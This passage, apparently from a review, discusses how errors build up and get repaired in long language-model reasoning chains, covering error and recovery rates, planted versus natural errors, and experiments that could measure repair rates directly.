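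*FoE* (2026) found a similar decline in Qwen3-8B. A reasoning model often solves a problem several times within one trace, and Qwen3-8B was worse at correcting errors in its later attempts than in its first. The researchers also inserted text that pointed out errors early in a trace. The model sometimes corrected the error, but at other times it refused or made only a fake correction, so even a clear warning didn't make repair close to certain.

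### Do errors come independently?

The error rate $e$ need not be constant either. At the same average rate, errors concentrated in some problems affect fewer chains than errors spread evenly. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and a mistake in 2% of steps on the other half. The average is still 1%, but without any repair 51% of 200-step chains would be free of mistakes, compared with 13% if every problem had the 1% rate.

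Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a related argument about tokens. They divide a text into $k$ key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, and $n-k$ others that the surrounding text makes easy to predict:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If the error rate on non-key tokens is close to zero, whether a text is correct depends almost entirely on the key tokens. A 2,000-token text with 180 key tokens and a 1% error rate on those tokens would be correct 16% of the time. If the same rate applied to all 2,000 tokens, the text would almost never be correct.

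Whether the decay remains exponential depends on how $k$ grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that $k$ grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. The main measurement they cite, from other researchers, is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but this doesn't show such a slowdown. If the share stays at 9%, the number of key tokens doubles when the text does, and the decay is slower but still exponential. They also cite the large gains from taking a majority vote over several answers as evidence against independent errors. But independent errors would usually lead to different wrong answers, so voting would help then too. They describe their framework as a synthesis and have not fitted it to data. It also doesn't model repair, although they mention self-correction as one reason to doubt the older argument.

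Errors can also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a failure rate that grows along the chain,

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

where $\bar q$ is the rate after correct steps and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ is the influence of earlier errors. If both were 0.01, the failure rate would reach about 7% by step 200. The researchers offer the formula as an intuition and did not estimate its parameters. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) adds another reason for later steps to be less reliable, which is that a model may lose effective access to earlier findings as the chain grows.

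*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) suggests, as a possible interpretation of its multiplication results, that a model may detect that it has written something wrong and still go on producing wrong text. An error would then both raise $e$ and lower $r$. Nobody has yet measured the size of such an effect in long reasoning.

The two-state model ignores all such influences because it assumes the next state depends only on the current one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a similar assumption to work out how long a chain can safely be, but notes that this misses some dependencies, since a language model reads everything it has written so far.

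### Some errors may never be repaired

The share of sound chains levels off only if every error has some chance of repair. Two models could both recover from 90% of errors planted 50 steps before the end, even if one repairs any error with probability 0.045 per step while the other repairs 90% of errors immediately and never repairs the rest. If each model makes an error at 1% of steps, about 82% of each model's chains would be sound at step 200. At step 1,000, the first model would still have 82% sound, but the second would have only 37%, and its share would keep falling towards zero.

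The evidence suggests that real errors vary in how easily models recover from them. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, repeated attempts succeeded at a minority of the points where a model's own reasoning had gone wrong and seldom at the others. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) suggests why. It distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible problem such as a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model questions a step without a visible problem. Models escaped wrong paths mainly through reactive correction. Proactive correction was largely absent from conventional models but appeared consistently in reasoning models.

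An error that leads to no contradiction can persist however long the chain becomes. These counts come only from traces in which the model made an error, corrected it and reached the right answer, so they show how successful corrections happen but not how many errors go uncorrected. A misread question often leads to no contradiction, and a recovery rate for wrong sums doesn't measure how likely the model is to correct a misreading.

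### Easy problems and silent recoveries

Many experimenters plant errors only in problems the model has already solved. Long chains are more common on hard problems, where the model probably makes more mistakes and repairs fewer. If $e$ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while $r$ falls from 0.045 to 0.02, the level drops from 82% to 50%. Kang's team also found that reasoning models check their answers less often on hard problems than on easy ones, which gives them fewer chances to correct errors on the hard ones.

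Silent recoveries can also distort the estimated repair rate. In Jia and Mu's study, nearly all of Gemma's recoveries on GSM8K were silent. If the model solved the problem again from the question, it did not repair the chain, but the conversion formula would still turn that one new solution into a repair rate spread over all the remaining steps. Starting over works on a three-step word problem, but it is much less likely to work on a problem that needs 200 steps, because the model would have to reproduce the whole chain.

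Dziri and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of the right answers came with at least one error in the intermediate values. They took this as a sign of memorisation. Whatever the cause, the answers did not fully depend on the written steps being correct, so the error rate of the steps could not predict the accuracy of the answers.

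In an experiment in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models to simplify a problem in stages and varied how often the models wrote out its current state. Models that wrote it out often tended to pass an error on to later states, while those that wrote it out rarely were more likely to recover. When the researchers inserted a state from a different problem, the models that wrote often tended to drop their earlier reasoning and simplify the inserted state correctly.

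A model that never wrote out a state solved 59% of the problems, about the same as the 56% for a model trained to answer without reasoning. So a model can be robust to wrong steps because it makes little use of its steps, in which case it also gains little from them. The pattern comes from models trained for one task and may not hold for large reasoning models, but it is a reason to doubt that a high recovery rate means long chains are safe.

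### From planted errors to natural ones

The largest uncertainty is whether a recovery rate for planted errors applies to a model's own errors. In the table above, changing $R$ from 90% to 10% at 50 remaining steps lowers the share of sound chains from 82% to 25%. Some studies report a gap of roughly that size between recovery rates for planted and natural errors, although differences in difficulty and scoring account for part of it.

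Kang's fine-tuned models turned a wrong candidate answer into a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often models repair errors naturally. The traces that people checked contained about four candidate answers each. With three more chances at those rates, a model would correct 10% to 17% of its wrong first answers. This estimate excludes slips that the model repairs before it states an answer.

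*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The researchers propose that stronger models make deeper errors that are hard to correct, while weaker models also make shallow ones that are easy to fix. This hypothesis is based on a few models. If it is right, a stronger model could recover from more planted errors than a weaker one and still repair a smaller share of its own. Its chains could still be more reliable because it makes fewer errors. A forecast depends as much on the error rate $e$ as on the recovery rate $r$, but experiments with planted errors do not measure $e$.

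### Measuring the repair rate directly

To estimate both rates, researchers would need to label natural traces to the end. PRM800K, a widely used collection of human step labels, stops at the first error, so Gan's team had few examples of what happens afterwards and used a language model to label about 10,000 pairs of steps.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) gives suitable rules for labelling steps. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while a step that corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach counts as correct. The labels should also record whether the model used the wrong value and whether the final answer was right. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that repeating an error does not by itself show that a model relied on it, and that accepting a local correction does not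 mean that the model recovered the final answer. With these labels, $e$ is the share of sound steps followed by a break, and $r$ is the share of unsound steps followed by a repair.

Another experiment would test whether $r$ stays the same however long an error has stood. Researchers could cut a model's own faulty traces 1, 5, 20 and 50 steps after the first error, draw many continuations from each cut, and run each continuation for the same number of steps. If $r$ is constant, all four cuts should give the same recovery rate. A lower rate at later cuts would mean that errors become harder to repair over time. Researchers could also follow the uncut traces to see whether some errors are permanent. If so, the share of unrepaired errors would level off above zero.

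Researchers could compare natural and planted errors fairly by starting both from the same correct partial solution. One group of continuations would follow the model's own mistake and the other a planted mistake, with equal room to recover. The problems should include ones that the model usually fails. Researchers could also score the reasoning separately from the answer, so that a new solution in the answer doesn't count as a repair of the reasoning.

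Researchers could estimate $e$ and $r$ on short problems and use them to predict accuracy on longer versions of the same task, such as additions with more terms. The tests would need to run to around 1,000 steps to distinguish the two models with a 90% recovery rate, which would look the same at 200 steps.
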